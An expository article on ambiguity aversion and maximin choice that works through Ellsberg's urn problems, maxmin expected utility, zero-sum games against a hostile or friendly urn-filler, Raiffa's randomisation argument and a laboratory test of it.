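# Ambiguity aversion as a defence against exploitation by those who design the environment

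## What are ambiguity aversion and maximin choice?

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for bets with known odds over comparable bets with unknown odds. For example, someone shows it if she would rather bet $100 on a coin toss than on a match in a sport she has never watched, when she has no idea which team is better. Economists and philosophers have argued about this preference since the early 1960s, mostly because it is common, people stand by it after reflection, and it conflicts with the standard theory of rational choice. Maximin choice means choosing the option whose worst case is best. The best-known formal account of ambiguity aversion is a version of maximin.

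Unknown odds often come from a person, such as a bookmaker, a rival or a seller who knows a car's faults, though most of that argument treats them as a fact of nature. If that person gains from the bettor's mistakes, ambiguity aversion may be a defence and not just a preference.

### Risk, ambiguity and a single probability

An agent faces risk when she knows the probabilities of the outcomes, as with a fair die, and ambiguity when she doesn't. Writers often credit this distinction to the economist Frank Knight, who separated "risk" from "uncertainty" in 1921. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in their survey *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, point out that Knight's distinction was slightly different, between odds that someone can deduce or measure and odds that nobody can. He thought people would form a probability estimate in either case and act on it.

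The statistician Leonard Savage gave that thought its standard form in 1954. In his theory an act assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world, and a list of postulates constrains the agent's preferences among acts. If her preferences satisfy the postulates, she behaves as though she had one probability distribution P over the states and one utility function u over the outcomes, and ranked each act f by its expected utility:

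E_P[u(f)] = the sum, over all states s, of P(s) × u(f(s))

The probabilities here are subjective, and an observer infers them from the agent's bets. If the agent would rather stake a prize on rain than on a coin landing heads, she thinks rain is more likely. On Savage's theory, an agent with no data still acts on some P, and she treats a guess of one half the same as a measured probability of one half, so ambiguity doesn't affect her choices.

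### Ellsberg's urns

Daniel Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described situations in which many sensible people violate Savage's postulates and do not want to change their choices. His main example is an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion that the chooser does not know. The chooser bets on one ball drawn at random, and makes two separate choices, first between bets I and II and then between bets III and IV.

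| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 | between 0 and 2/3 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 | between 1/3 and 1 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

A very frequent response, Ellsberg reported, is to prefer I to II and IV to III, which means taking the known odds both times. Later experiments, according to Machina and Siniscalchi, confirmed the pattern. These are the Ellsberg choices, and no single probability distribution can produce them:

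Preferring I to II requires P(red) > P(black).

Preferring IV to III requires P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), and so P(black) > P(red).

Risk aversion cannot explain the pattern, because all four bets have the same two prizes and the argument holds for any utility function that ranks $100 above nothing. The pattern violates the postulate Savage called the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if two acts pay the same in some state, the size of that shared payoff should not affect the choice between them. The choice between bets I and II differs from the choice between bets III and IV only in the shared payoff on yellow, which is nothing in the first choice and $100 in the second. The principle does not take into account that adding yellow to a bet on black turns unknown odds into known ones, while adding yellow to a bet on red does the reverse.

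Ellsberg tried the problems on his colleagues and gave them time to reconsider. Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu stuck to the postulates. Jacob Marschak violated them cheerfully, and Howard Raiffa violated them but felt guilty. Savage himself wanted to keep the choices that violated them when Ellsberg last tested him. This evidence is anecdotal, and Ellsberg called the observations nonexperimental. But it is the right kind of evidence for his purpose, because Savage had defended the postulates as rules that a thoughtful person would want to obey, and some of Ellsberg's thoughtful colleagues did not want to obey them.

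A second example uses two urns of 100 balls each. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds red and black balls in an unknown ratio. Most people do not care which colour they bet on in either urn, but they prefer to draw from the known urn whichever colour wins. Many will accept a slightly lower chance of winning to do so, and still choose the known urn when only 49 of its balls are winners.

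### Judging a bet by its worst odds

Abraham Wald introduced maximin to statistics in the 1940s. In *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, Sniedovich illustrates the rule with three options and five scenarios. The first option yields 5, 4, 4, 6 or 9 depending on the scenario, the second yields 8, 9, 7, 1 or 2, and the third yields 8, 8, 3, 7 or 5. Their worst payoffs, which decision theorists call their security levels, are 4, 1 and 3, so maximin selects the first option even though it is the best in only one scenario. "Minimax" is the same rule stated for losses, and selects the option whose largest possible loss is smallest.

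Someone who applied this rule strictly to the urn would be indifferent among the four bets, because each pays nothing if the wrong colour comes up. Ellsberg noticed this. The people he questioned seemed to care about the worst odds they might reasonably be facing rather than the worst prize.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, turned that idea into a full theory, which they published in final form in 1989. Their agent has too little information to settle on one distribution, so she keeps a whole set C of them, her set of priors. She values an act by the lowest expected utility that any member of the set gives it:

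V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

She chooses the act with the highest V. This rule is called maxmin expected utility (MEU). If C has only one member, the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility.

For the urn, set the utility of $100 at 1 and of nothing at 0. The chance of red is 1/3. Let the chance of black range from 1/3 − x to 1/3 + x, for some x between 0 and 1/3, with yellow taking up the remainder. Then:

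- V(I) = 1/3
- V(II) = 1/3 − x
- V(III) = 2/3 − x
- V(IV) = 2/3

For any x above zero, the agent prefers I to II and IV to III, which are the Ellsberg choices. She avoids the contradiction because she judges each bet by its own worst-case distribution. The worst case for bet II is an urn with few black balls, and the worst case for bet III is an urn with many. The larger x is, the worse the known odds she will accept in place of bet II, since she would give it up for any bet with a known chance of winning above 1/3 − x.

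The source of x is less clear. It could describe the facts, in which case x should be 1/3, because nothing the chooser has been told rules out 60 black balls or none. It could instead describe her caution, and Ellsberg's own rule fits this reading. He doubted that anyone should look only at the worst case, and proposed ranking acts by a weighted average of two expected payoffs, the one under the agent's best estimate and the worst one. The weight on the first, ρ, rises with her confidence in the estimate. If her best estimate for this urn is one third for each colour, the rule gives exactly the MEU ranking with x = (1 − ρ)/3. Ellsberg's illustrative ρ of 1/4 makes x equal to 1/4. If a small sample of balls raises ρ to 3/4, x falls to 1/12. Gilboa and Schmeidler allow both readings. C may hold an agent's personal priors, or the distributions that are possible in a statistical problem, in which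 case their axioms support Wald's criterion. The difference matters a good deal when a real opponent chooses from the set.

Under those axioms, MEU gives up part of the independence condition in standard expected utility. The full condition says that if an agent prefers f to g, she must also prefer a mixture of f with any third act h to the same mixture of g with h. Gilboa and Schmeidler keep it only where h has the same outcome in every state, because an h that varies across states can serve as a hedge. Suppose that for the urn of unknown ratio an agent's priors put the chance of red anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7. A bet on red is worth 0.3 to her, and so is a bet on black. An even mixture of the two is worth 0.5, because it gives her a 0.5 chance of the prize whichever colour is drawn. She values the two bets equally but values their mixture more than either, which the full independence condition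 forbids. Mixing with a constant h can't have this effect, because a constant h doesn't offset the variation in a bet's outcomes.

The second unusual axiom, uncertainty aversion, allows her to prefer the hedge. If she is indifferent between two acts, she must like a mixture of them at least as much as either one. An agent satisfies both axioms and the standard conditions (complete and transitive preferences, continuity, and never ranking an act below one that is no better in any state) exactly when the formula represents her preferences for some set C and utility function u. Unless she is indifferent among all acts, only one closed and convex C does so.

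A set of priors either includes a distribution or excludes it. *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences* (Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini, 2006) replaces the set with a penalty c(P), which is larger for distributions that the agent takes less seriously. The agent values an act f at the minimum of E_P[u(f)] + c(P) over all distributions P. MEU is the case where the penalty is zero inside C and infinite outside it.

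### Zero-sum games and the minimax theorem

Maximin is also used in game theory, where an opponent may actually be doing the minimising. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is always the other side's loss. Suppose a hider must put a prize under one of two cups. The prize is worth $1 if he puts it under the left cup and $3 if he puts it under the right. A chooser who hasn't seen where he put it lifts one cup. If she finds the prize, he pays her that amount. If not, she gets nothing. Both care only about expected money.

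| | Prize under left | Prize under right |
|---|---|---|
| Chooser lifts left | $1 | $0 |
| Chooser lifts right | $0 | $3 |

If the chooser always lifts the same cup, she isn't guaranteed anything, because a hider who expects this will put the prize under the other one. She does better with a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose she lifts the left cup with probability p. Her expected payoff in dollars is p if the prize is on the left and 3(1 − p) if it is on the right. The smaller of these is largest when they are equal, at p = 3/4, and she then expects 75 cents wherever the prize is. That is her security level, which now means the expected payoff that a policy guarantees whatever the other side does.

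The hider can do the same calculation. If he uses the left cup with probability q, the chooser expects q dollars from lifting the left cup and 3(1 − q) dollars from lifting the right. He wants to make the larger of these as small as possible, and he again does this by making them equal, at q = 3/4. She then expects 75 cents whichever cup she lifts.

So the most that she can guarantee is also the least to which he can hold her. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this is no accident of the numbers. His minimax theorem covers every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions, as long as both sides may randomise:

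max over her strategies of (min over his) = min over his strategies of (max over hers)

If the players can't randomise, the two sides of the equation differ. The most she can guarantee herself by sticking to one cup is $0, and the lowest limit he can put on her winnings by sticking to one hiding place is $1. The pair of three-quarter strategies is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could gain by changing only their own strategy.

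Like an MEU agent, the chooser finds each option's lowest expected payoff over the possibilities outside her control, then picks the option for which it is highest. Her randomising, like the mixture of red and black bets, makes her payoff insensitive to what she does not know. Dominiak and Duersch (2015), in *Benevolent and Malevolent Ellsberg Games*, describe the MEU agent as playing a zero-sum game against a malevolent Nature that picks the distribution she would like least. They also point out the oddity that this malevolence is part of the agent's preferences and does not depend on her situation. The agent values bets on an urn the same way whether a friend or an enemy filled it, unless someone changes C.

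### Ellsberg's condition on the person offering the bets

Ellsberg took care to exclude adversaries from his example. In his 1962 doctoral thesis, as Dominiak and Duersch quote it, he asks the reader to imagine that the person offering the gambles neither chose the urn's contents nor learned them from anyone. That person "knows no more about the contents" than the chooser does, so his offers give her no information. Dominiak and Duersch know of no experiment that fully meets this condition, and it plainly fails in the usual case where the experimenters fill the urn themselves.

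Ellsberg's 1961 article already raises this worry. The subject wonders whether the experimenter has rigged the urn, how he would carry out a trick, and what other bets he will offer. However, she uses the answers only as evidence for weighing the possible distributions against each other, and she may remain unsure of the result.

The condition fails when the other party knows or controls more than the chooser and profits when the chooser loses. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, severely criticise ambiguity aversion as a general theory of rational choice. Yet they hold that it is a rational strategic response when an opponent can manipulate the odds, and a mistake only when nobody can. If they are right, someone facing an unknown urn should ask who had access to it.

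A designer is an agent who chooses the odds, the options or the information that someone else faces. In the urn example, the outcome depends heavily on which of these he controls. Suppose first that he sets the odds and must pay out any prize. If he expects the chooser to take bet II, he puts in no black balls, and her chance of winning is zero. If he expects bet III, he puts in 60 black balls, and her chance is 1/3. These are the worst cases in the MEU calculation with x at its maximum, but here they actually happen. The odds depend on what he expects her to do, so she cannot estimate them first and choose afterwards.

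Now suppose that he cannot touch the urn and only picks which bets to offer. A fair coin has decided whether the urn holds 15 black balls or 45, and he has looked inside. Before he offers a bet, the chance of drawing black is 1/3, the same as red. But if he offers a bet on black only when there are 15 black balls, the chance given his offer is 1/6. A chooser who worked out her odds before hearing the offer would pay twice what the bet is worth.

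## Why is maximin rational when an opponent sets the odds?

If the person who fills an urn can predict the chooser's plan and has to pay her winnings, he will fill the urn so that her plan earns as little as he can arrange. Her best plan is then the one whose lowest earnings are highest, which is the maximin choice. She is maximising her expected winnings with an accurate view of how he will respond, so the choice doesn't require pessimism.

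### Security levels and exploitability

Let u(a, d) be the agent's expected payoff when she follows policy a and the designer picks design d. A policy can be a single action or a rule for choosing at random. Three quantities follow from u:

Security level of a: s(a) = min over d of u(a, d)

Best guarantee: v = max over a of s(a)

Exploitability of a: v − s(a)

Exploitability is zero for a maximin policy and positive for every other policy. In the cup game, where v is 75 cents, always lifting the left cup has a security level of zero, so its exploitability is 75 cents. Choosing a cup by tossing a fair coin earns an average of 50 cents if the prize is on the left and $1.50 if it is on the right, so its security level is 50 cents and its exploitability is 25 cents.

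The agent can guarantee herself her maximin payoff, v, without knowing anything about the designer's aims, beliefs or skill. In a zero-sum game, the designer can also hold her to v, by von Neumann's minimax theorem. She is therefore relying on him to make a mistake if she plans to earn more than v, and he can profit at her expense if her policy guarantees less.

Maximin guarantees a payoff against a designer only if the agent takes the minimum over everything the designer can do. So x, the width of her set of priors for Ellsberg's urn, should describe the facts rather than her caution. When a hostile designer can put in anything from 0 to 60 black balls, only x = 1/3 gives a guarantee. A moderately cautious agent with x = 1/12 treats a bet on black as a 1/4 chance of winning, so she prefers it to a known 20% chance of the same prize. The designer leaves out the black balls, and she wins nothing.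 She applied maximin correctly, but her set of priors did not include the urn she faced.

### One bet against a hostile filler

Suppose the agent faces the 90-ball urn again, with a single bet that pays $100 if she wins. She can bet on red, which has a 1/3 chance, or on black, which has a chance between 0 and 2/3. The security level is 1/3 for red and 0 for black. Randomising doesn't help her, because if she bets on black with probability q, her worst-case chance of winning is (1 − q)/3. So v is 1/3, or an expected payoff of $33.33.

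Suppose she maximises expected utility and puts the chance of black at 35%. She bets on black, expecting that choice to gain her about $1.67. A filler who foresees this puts in no black balls, so she wins nothing. The exploitability of her policy is 1/3, which is the whole value of the bet.

The same belief would do little harm if nobody had chosen the contents with her in mind. If the true chance of black is b, betting on black instead of red lowers her chance of winning by 1/3 − b, which is less than the error in her estimate, 0.35 − b. An estimate that is three percentage points too high therefore lowers her chance of winning by less than three points.

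A hostile filler breaks this link because he responds to her choice, which switches from red to black when her estimate passes one third. At an estimate of 33% she bets on red and her expected winnings are $33.33, but at 34% she bets on black and wins nothing. He doesn't need to predict her choice very well, because leaving out the black balls costs him nothing if she bets on red.

Sniedovich suggests viewing maximin's conservatism as an insurance premium against the worst case. On the agent's own estimate, the premium for betting on red is $1.67 and the insured loss is $33.33. But against this filler she pays no premium, because the 35% chance she seems to give up does not exist, and she would stop believing in it if she thought about his motives.

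The filler's job gets harder if the chooser can also bet on yellow. Experimenters often let people pick their own winning colour, to allay the suspicion that someone has rigged the urn against a colour fixed in advance. If he expects her to bet on black, he will leave out the black balls, but then yellow has a 2/3 chance and she would do better to bet on that. The same happens in reverse if he expects yellow. If neither side randomises, the only stable pair of choices is for him to put in 30 black and 30 yellow balls and for her to bet on red. Dominiak and Duersch get the corresponding result for Ellsberg's two-urn problem when the chooser makes only one bet. In both cases, ordinary expected payoffs explain the choice of known odds without assuming a taste for them. She could do equally well by tossing a coin between black and yellow, provided that the filler can't see the toss before he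 fills the urn.

### Ellsberg's two choices as one game

Ellsberg's own problem involves two choices from one urn, which makes it a different game. The idea of analysing it as a zero-sum game goes back to Schneeweiss (1968), who calculated the maximin solutions in *Spieltheoretische Analyse des Ellsberg-Paradoxons* ("game-theoretic analysis of the Ellsberg paradox") and returned to the subject in 1973. Dominiak and Duersch worked out the equilibria for urn-fillers with different motives.

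In their version the urn holds 30 balls. Ten are red, and the filler decides how many of the other 20 are black, with yellow making up the remainder. The chooser picks bet I or II, and then bet III or IV. Each winning bet pays $1. Someone then draws a ball for the first bet, puts it back, and draws again for the second. If n is the number of black balls, the chooser's four possible policies have these expected winnings in dollars:

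- Known odds (bets I and IV): 1/3 + 2/3 = 1
- Unknown odds (bets II and III): n/30 + (30 − n)/30 = 1
- Black (bets II and IV): n/30 + 2/3
- Yellow (bets I and III): 1/3 + (30 − n)/30

The last two policies suit someone who thinks one colour is more common. A hostile filler loses whatever the chooser wins. Each cell of the table gives the chooser's expected payoff first and the filler's second.

| Hostile filler | Known odds | Unknown odds | Black | Yellow |
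|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 black balls | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | 2/3, −2/3 | 4/3, −4/3 |
| 10 black balls | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| 20 black balls | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | 4/3, −4/3 | 2/3, −2/3 |
| Chooser's security level | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Exploitability | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The most she can guarantee herself is $1, and the filler can limit her to that by putting in ten black balls. If she bets on black both times, he will leave out the black balls, and if she bets on yellow both times, he will put in 20. Either way, she will wish she had bet on the other colour, so neither policy can be part of an equilibrium unless someone randomises. If both players care only about expected money, the game has two equilibria in pure strategies, meaning without randomising. He puts in ten black balls in both equilibria, and she takes either the known odds in both problems or the unknown odds in both.

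There are also infinitely many equilibria that involve randomising. For example, she can bet on black in both problems or on yellow in both, with equal probability, while he puts in ten black balls on average. Her expected winnings are $1 in all of them.

Letting her replace black with yellow in the bets doesn't change the value of this game. Dominiak and Duersch find mirror images of the same equilibria, and they point out that suspicion of the person filling the urn has no effect here, because he can't stack it in his favour. With a single bet on a colour fixed in advance, he could reduce her chance of winning to zero. In the paired game he can hurt only a chooser who leans towards one colour, and then by at most a third of a dollar.

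### The same urn with a friendly filler

Now suppose the filler receives the same amount as the chooser instead of paying it. The urn, the bets and her information are unchanged.

| Friendly filler | Known odds | Unknown odds | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 black balls | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2/3, 2/3 | 4/3, 4/3 |
| 10 black balls | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 20 black balls | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 4/3, 4/3 | 2/3, 2/3 |

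The two equilibria with ten black balls remain, since neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, but there are two more. The filler can put in 20 black balls while the chooser bets on black, or he can put in none while she bets on yellow. Both players then expect $1.33, more than either expects in the equilibria with ten black balls. Dominiak and Duersch note that a chooser would pick these policies if she ranked each policy by its best case.

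Her security levels are the same as before, because they depend on what the filler can do, not on what he wants. Following maximin costs her nothing against an enemy but may cost her 33 cents with a friend, if the two can agree on a colour first. If each tosses a coin to pick a colour, they match half the time, and her average is (4/3 + 2/3)/2 = $1, no better than taking the known odds. In the laboratory, fewer people took the known odds in both problems when the filler was friendly.

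In both games, she knows equally little about the odds and faces the same range of possible urns. Only the filler's motive differs, so that motive is the reason for caution. It determines whether betting on one colour invites the filler to cheat her or is a reasonable attempt to coordinate.

### The unknown odds are also safe

The hostile game doesn't fully justify the Ellsberg choices. A chooser who takes the unknown odds in both problems also has a security level of $1, because each extra black ball improves bet II by as much as it worsens bet III. If everyone cares only about expected money, this policy is as good a defence as taking the known odds. The game rules out favouring one colour, but it doesn't explain why people prefer known odds to unknown ones.

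Attitudes to risk can break the tie. When the chooser takes the unknown odds, the filler can change how much her winnings vary but not their average. With no black balls in the urn, bet II always loses and bet III always wins, so he pays $1. With 15 black balls, each bet has an even chance of winning, and he pays nothing, $1 or $2 with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4.

If the filler is risk averse and expects her to take the unknown odds, he leaves out the black balls to make his payment certain. She would then do better by betting on yellow, which is worth $1.33. If he enjoys risk, he puts in 15 black balls, and she would do better by betting on black, which is worth $1.17. Taking the unknown odds is therefore not a best reply in either case. If she takes the known odds, the number of black balls affects neither the average nor the spread of her winnings, so he has no reason to move away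 from ten, whatever his attitude to risk. Dominiak and Duersch conclude that the unknown-odds equilibrium exists only if the filler is risk neutral. Otherwise, the known-odds equilibrium is the only pure-strategy equilibrium in the hostile game.

In this equilibrium analysis, the chooser's attitude to risk doesn't matter. With ten black balls in the urn, all four policies give her a 2/9 chance of winning $2, a 5/9 chance of winning $1 and a 2/9 chance of winning nothing. With any other number, betting on the more favourable colour is better for her whether or not she minds risk.

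Her attitude to risk does matter if she compares guarantees, because the known odds have the higher guarantee unless she is exactly risk neutral. Let her utility of winning nothing be zero. The known odds then guarantee her an expected utility of (2/9)u(2) + (5/9)u(1). If she is risk averse, the worst urn for the unknown odds has 15 black balls and gives her (1/4)u(2) + (1/2)u(1). This is lower by (2u(1) − u(2))/36, which is positive for anyone who is risk averse. If she enjoys risk, the worst urn has no black balls, because that removes the risk, and the known odds are again better.

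Dominiak and Duersch prefer the equilibrium analysis in these cases because the players' gains and losses no longer cancel when measured in utility. Schneeweiss had already mentioned this drawback of maximin in 1973.

Either way, this is a weak reason to choose the known odds. When the stakes are a dollar or two, most people would hardly care whether they received $1 for certain or took a gamble that averages $1. The argument is much stronger for a single bet, where an agent who chooses the unknown odds can lose the bet's entire value.

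### The least favourable prior

Maximin looks like a rejection of Bayesian reasoning, because the agent never says how likely each design is. Wald showed that the two are closely related. For any prior π over designs, let u(a, π) be the expected payoff of policy a when π gives the probabilities of the designs. The most that an agent with that prior can expect is:

B(π) = max over a of u(a, π)

The least favourable prior is the one that minimises B(π). A hostile designer would choose this mixture of designs if the agent were going to learn the mixture and respond to it. Where the minimax theorem holds, the minimum of B(π) is v.

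A maximin policy is therefore also a Bayesian best reply to the least favourable prior. It earns at least v against every design, so it earns at least v on average against any mixture of designs. No policy can average more than v against that prior, so the maximin policy does as well against it as any policy can.

The converse is false, because a best reply to the least favourable prior earns v against that prior but may do much worse against a particular design. In the paired urn game, if a risk-neutral agent expects m black balls on average, the known odds are worth 1 to her, black is worth (20 + m)/30 and yellow is worth (40 − m)/30. The largest of these values is lowest at m = 10, where all three equal 1. So any prior with an average of ten black balls is least favourable, such as certainty that there are exactly ten or an even chance of none or 20.

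An agent with either prior is indifferent among all four policies. She could rationally bet on black in both problems, and a hostile filler who foresaw this would cut her expected winnings from $1 to 67 cents. If her estimate rises slightly, to 10.1 black balls, she strictly prefers black. She then expects to gain a third of a cent but exposes herself to a loss of 33 cents. She protects herself only by choosing the right policy among the best replies to the least favourable prior, and holding that prior doesn't ensure that she will choose it.

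In the single bet on red or black, by contrast, a sufficiently suspicious Bayesian is safe without having to break a tie. If she expects the chance of black to be b, her best expected payoff is the larger of 1/3 and b. This is lowest, at 1/3, whenever b is 1/3 or less, so there are many least favourable priors. At b = 1/3 she is indifferent and may make the unsafe bet on black. At any lower b, including when she is certain that there are no black balls, betting on red is her only best reply.

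Androulakis and Dimitrakakis (2014), in *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret*, study the same relation in problems where each action affects the situation the agent faces next. She does not know which process governs the results, and Nature picks the prior over processes. They explain when a safe policy will involve randomising. B(π) is always convex, because it is the largest of several quantities that each vary linearly with the prior. If it is smooth everywhere, some best reply to the least favourable prior earns the same amount against every process. But if the agent has only finitely many policies to choose from, B(π) consists of straight pieces that meet at corners. At a corner, several policies have the same expected payoff, but their payoffs change differently as the prior changes, so she may have to mix them to earn the same amount against every process.

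The cup game has such a corner where the hider uses the left cup three-quarters of the time. Lifting either cup is then a best reply, but only a mixture of the two is safe. The paired urn game also has a corner, at ten black balls, but the known odds are already even, so the chooser does not need to mix.

Androulakis and Dimitrakakis also describe a way to find the safe mixture by repeated play. The agent begins with equal weights on all her policies. In each round Nature picks the prior that is worst for the current mixture, and the agent shifts weight towards the policies that would have done well against it. If she has N policies and can calculate their payoffs exactly, and those payoffs lie between −1 and 1, then after K rounds the average of her mixtures has an exploitability of at most 2√(ln N / K). With four policies and 1,000 rounds that is about 0.07. They thought the method feasible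 for small problems but knew of no useful procedure for large ones, where even listing the policies is impractical. Someone facing a complicated opponent may therefore know that a maximin policy exists but be unable to find it.

### Preferences that look like play against Nature

In all these games the opponent is part of the situation. A theorem about ambiguity-averse preferences puts one into the formula instead. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2011), in *Uncertainty averse preferences*, consider an agent whose preferences are complete and transitive, who never ranks an act below one that is no better in any state, and who likes mixtures in the way that Gilboa and Schmeidler's uncertainty aversion axiom describes. Under some technical conditions, she values each act f at:

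V(f) = min over P of G(E_P[u(f)], P)

One can read this as a game in which Nature chooses the distribution P to make the agent's expected utility low, but incurs a penalty for some distributions. The function G combines expected utility with that penalty, and it rises with expected utility. If an act is worth t under every distribution, the lowest value of G over all P is t, so Nature can't lower the value of a sure thing. If G is the sum of expected utility and a penalty that depends only on P, the formula becomes the one Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini proposed, which includes MEU.

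Al-Najjar and Weinstein conclude from this result that an ambiguity-averse agent can't be distinguished by behaviour from a player in a game against someone who sets the odds. This supports their suggestion that people learn caution in real contests and carry it over to bets on urns. But it also means that an observer can't infer from the behaviour whether there is an opponent. Someone who dislikes betting on the weather in an unfamiliar country can satisfy every condition of the theorem. The formula then includes a hostile Nature who picks the chance of rain, though her bets have no effect on the actual chance.

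Such a formula can also include players other than a hostile Nature. *Cautious Dual-Self Expected Utility* (2025) weakens the uncertainty aversion axiom and represents the resulting preferences as a game between two selves in the agent's mind, whose play determines the belief she uses. The game is a way of describing her choices, so the paper does not have to assume that anyone literally has two selves.

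Schneeweiss himself later offered an explanation of the Ellsberg choices without an opponent, in *Resolving the Ellsberg Paradox by Assuming that People Evaluate Repetitive Sampling* (1999). The chooser imagines many draws from the same urn and cares about her average winnings. The average settles near 1/3 if she bets on red, but if she bets on black it settles near the actual proportion of black balls, which she doesn't know, so imagining more draws doesn't remove her uncertainty. A risk-averse chooser who considers black and yellow equally likely will then take the known odds in both problems. Schneeweiss admits that she is making a mistake, because there is only one draw, but she makes the same choices as someone who fears that a hostile opponent filled the urn.

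Even if a hostile filler exists, the formula may not describe the game he is playing. Dominiak and Duersch point out that in ambiguity models, Ellsberg's two choices are separate games, and Nature may pick a different urn for each. A real filler has to pick one urn for both. Suppose the prizes are $1 and a risk-neutral MEU agent, who allows for every possible urn, values the two unknown-odds bets separately. She values bet II at zero because there may be no black balls, and bet III at 33 cents because all 20 of the other balls may be black. Both can't be true of the same urn. She would therefore sell the bets, one at a time, for little more than 33 cents in total, though no filler could bring their combined expected value below a dollar.

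## What changes with the order of moves and with what the opponent knows?

An agent who assumes the worst also needs to know when her opponent moves and what he has seen by then, because the urn that is worst for a whole plan can differ from the urn that is worst for each part of it. That difference is why the MEU agent sold her two unknown-odds bets too cheaply.

### Raiffa's coin

Howard Raiffa replied to Ellsberg in 1961 with a way to remove the ambiguity. Take an urn of 100 green and yellow balls in an unknown ratio, and let g be the share of green balls. The chooser tosses a fair coin, then bets on green if it lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails. Her chance of winning is:

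½ × g + ½ × (1 − g) = ½

This holds for any value of g. So a person who prefers a known urn with only 49 winning balls out of 100 accepts a 49% chance of winning when she could have a 50% chance.

The calculation assumes that g is the same after heads as after tails. This is true if the filler closed the urn before the toss. It is also true if he fills the urn afterwards without knowing how the coin landed, so what matters is his information and not the time on the clock. But if he sees the coin first, he puts in only yellow balls after heads and only green balls after tails, and she never wins. Her guarantee depends on whether he has to pick one g for both results or can pick a separate g for each:

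He doesn't know the result: min over g of [½ × g + ½ × (1 − g)] = ½

He knows the result: ½ × [min over g of g] + ½ × [min over g of (1 − g)] = 0

The known urn with 49 winners is one percentage point worse than tossing the coin if the filler can't see the coin, and 49 points better if he can. In intermediate cases, he guesses her colour correctly with probability r and fills the unknown urn with the other colour. She then wins with probability 1 − r if she tosses, so she should take the known urn if he is right more than 51% of the time.

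Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms use a standard framework in which the uncertainty about the world resolves before the coin lands. That is why an even mixture of bets on red and black was worth 0.5 to an agent who put the chance of red between 0.3 and 0.7. Monet and Vergopoulos (2023), in *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty*, point out that assuming this order makes no difference for an expected-utility maximiser but rules out some plausible ambiguity-averse choices. If the coin lands first and Nature then picks the distribution, the mixture is worth only 0.3, the same as either bet alone.

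Randomising can also remove part of the ambiguity. In Ke and Zhang's *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion* (2020), Nature chooses a set of priors before the agent moves and then one prior from that set after she moves. Suppose a filler has locked 80 balls in an urn, either 30 red and 50 black or the reverse, and will add 20 more once he sees her bet. If 30 are red, a bet on red wins with probability at least 0.3 and a bet on black with probability at least 0.5, so tossing a fair coin to choose between them guarantees 0.4. The guarantee is the same if 50 are red, so the coin protects her from his choice of the first 80 balls.

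The chooser may also find it hard to commit to the coin's result. Suppose the urn is closed and the coin lands heads. She now faces a bet on green with unknown odds, and if she is ambiguity averse she would rather toss again or take the known urn. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, note that she could go on tossing forever, or give up and take the known urn. If the filler has not seen the coin, he learned nothing from the toss, so changing her mind is a mistake, and she loses the percentage point that the coin would have gained.

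Bade (2016) shows that nobody can distinguish ambiguity-averse agents who follow through with every plan that was optimal beforehand from Bayesians. Bade therefore also considers agents who keep to their optimal plans when these involve no randomising, but don't always abide by the result of a coin toss.

### Do people use the coin?

Kuzmics and colleagues tested Raiffa's argument on students in Santa Barbara. One box held 49 white and 51 red balls, and another held 100 green and yellow balls in a ratio the experimenters did not disclose. Each of the 364 participants made one bet, which paid $10 if their colour was drawn. Everyone could bet on white, green or yellow. Some could also choose a coin bet, in which a participant drew the balls and then tossed a coin to decide whether the bet was on green or yellow. The experimenters carried out the bet, so nobody could back out after the toss.

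Some groups first watched short videos. One video holds the colour of the ball fixed and averages over the coin toss, which gives a 50% chance of winning for either colour. The other holds the result of the toss fixed and considers the ball, which leaves the chance of winning unknown after either heads or tails. Both are accurate, and they correspond to the two calculations above. The experimenters had filled the box before anyone tossed a coin, so the 50% guarantee was sound. The groups without the coin option heard about an imaginary coin instead.

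| Video shown | No coin option: white | No coin option: green or yellow | Coin option: white | Coin option: green or yellow | Coin option: coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 55% | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| Averages over the coin | 27% | 73% | 29% | 4% | 67% |
| Takes the coin as given | not run | not run | 41% | 18% | 41% |
| Both | 58% | 42% | 23% | 21% | 55% |

With no video, more people chose white than the coin, although the coin guaranteed them a better chance. A video explaining the hedge made the coin the most popular choice, and it remained so when people also saw a video arguing the other side. Among people without the coin option, the two videos together seemed to make white more popular, though the rise may be due to chance. After both videos, 58% chose white without the coin option and 23% chose it with the option. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001),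 although the researchers chose the comparison after seeing the data. They suggest that people who dislike ambiguity would value a device that commits them to a random choice. Some of the 23% who still chose white may not have cared, since they each gave up an expected 10 cents.

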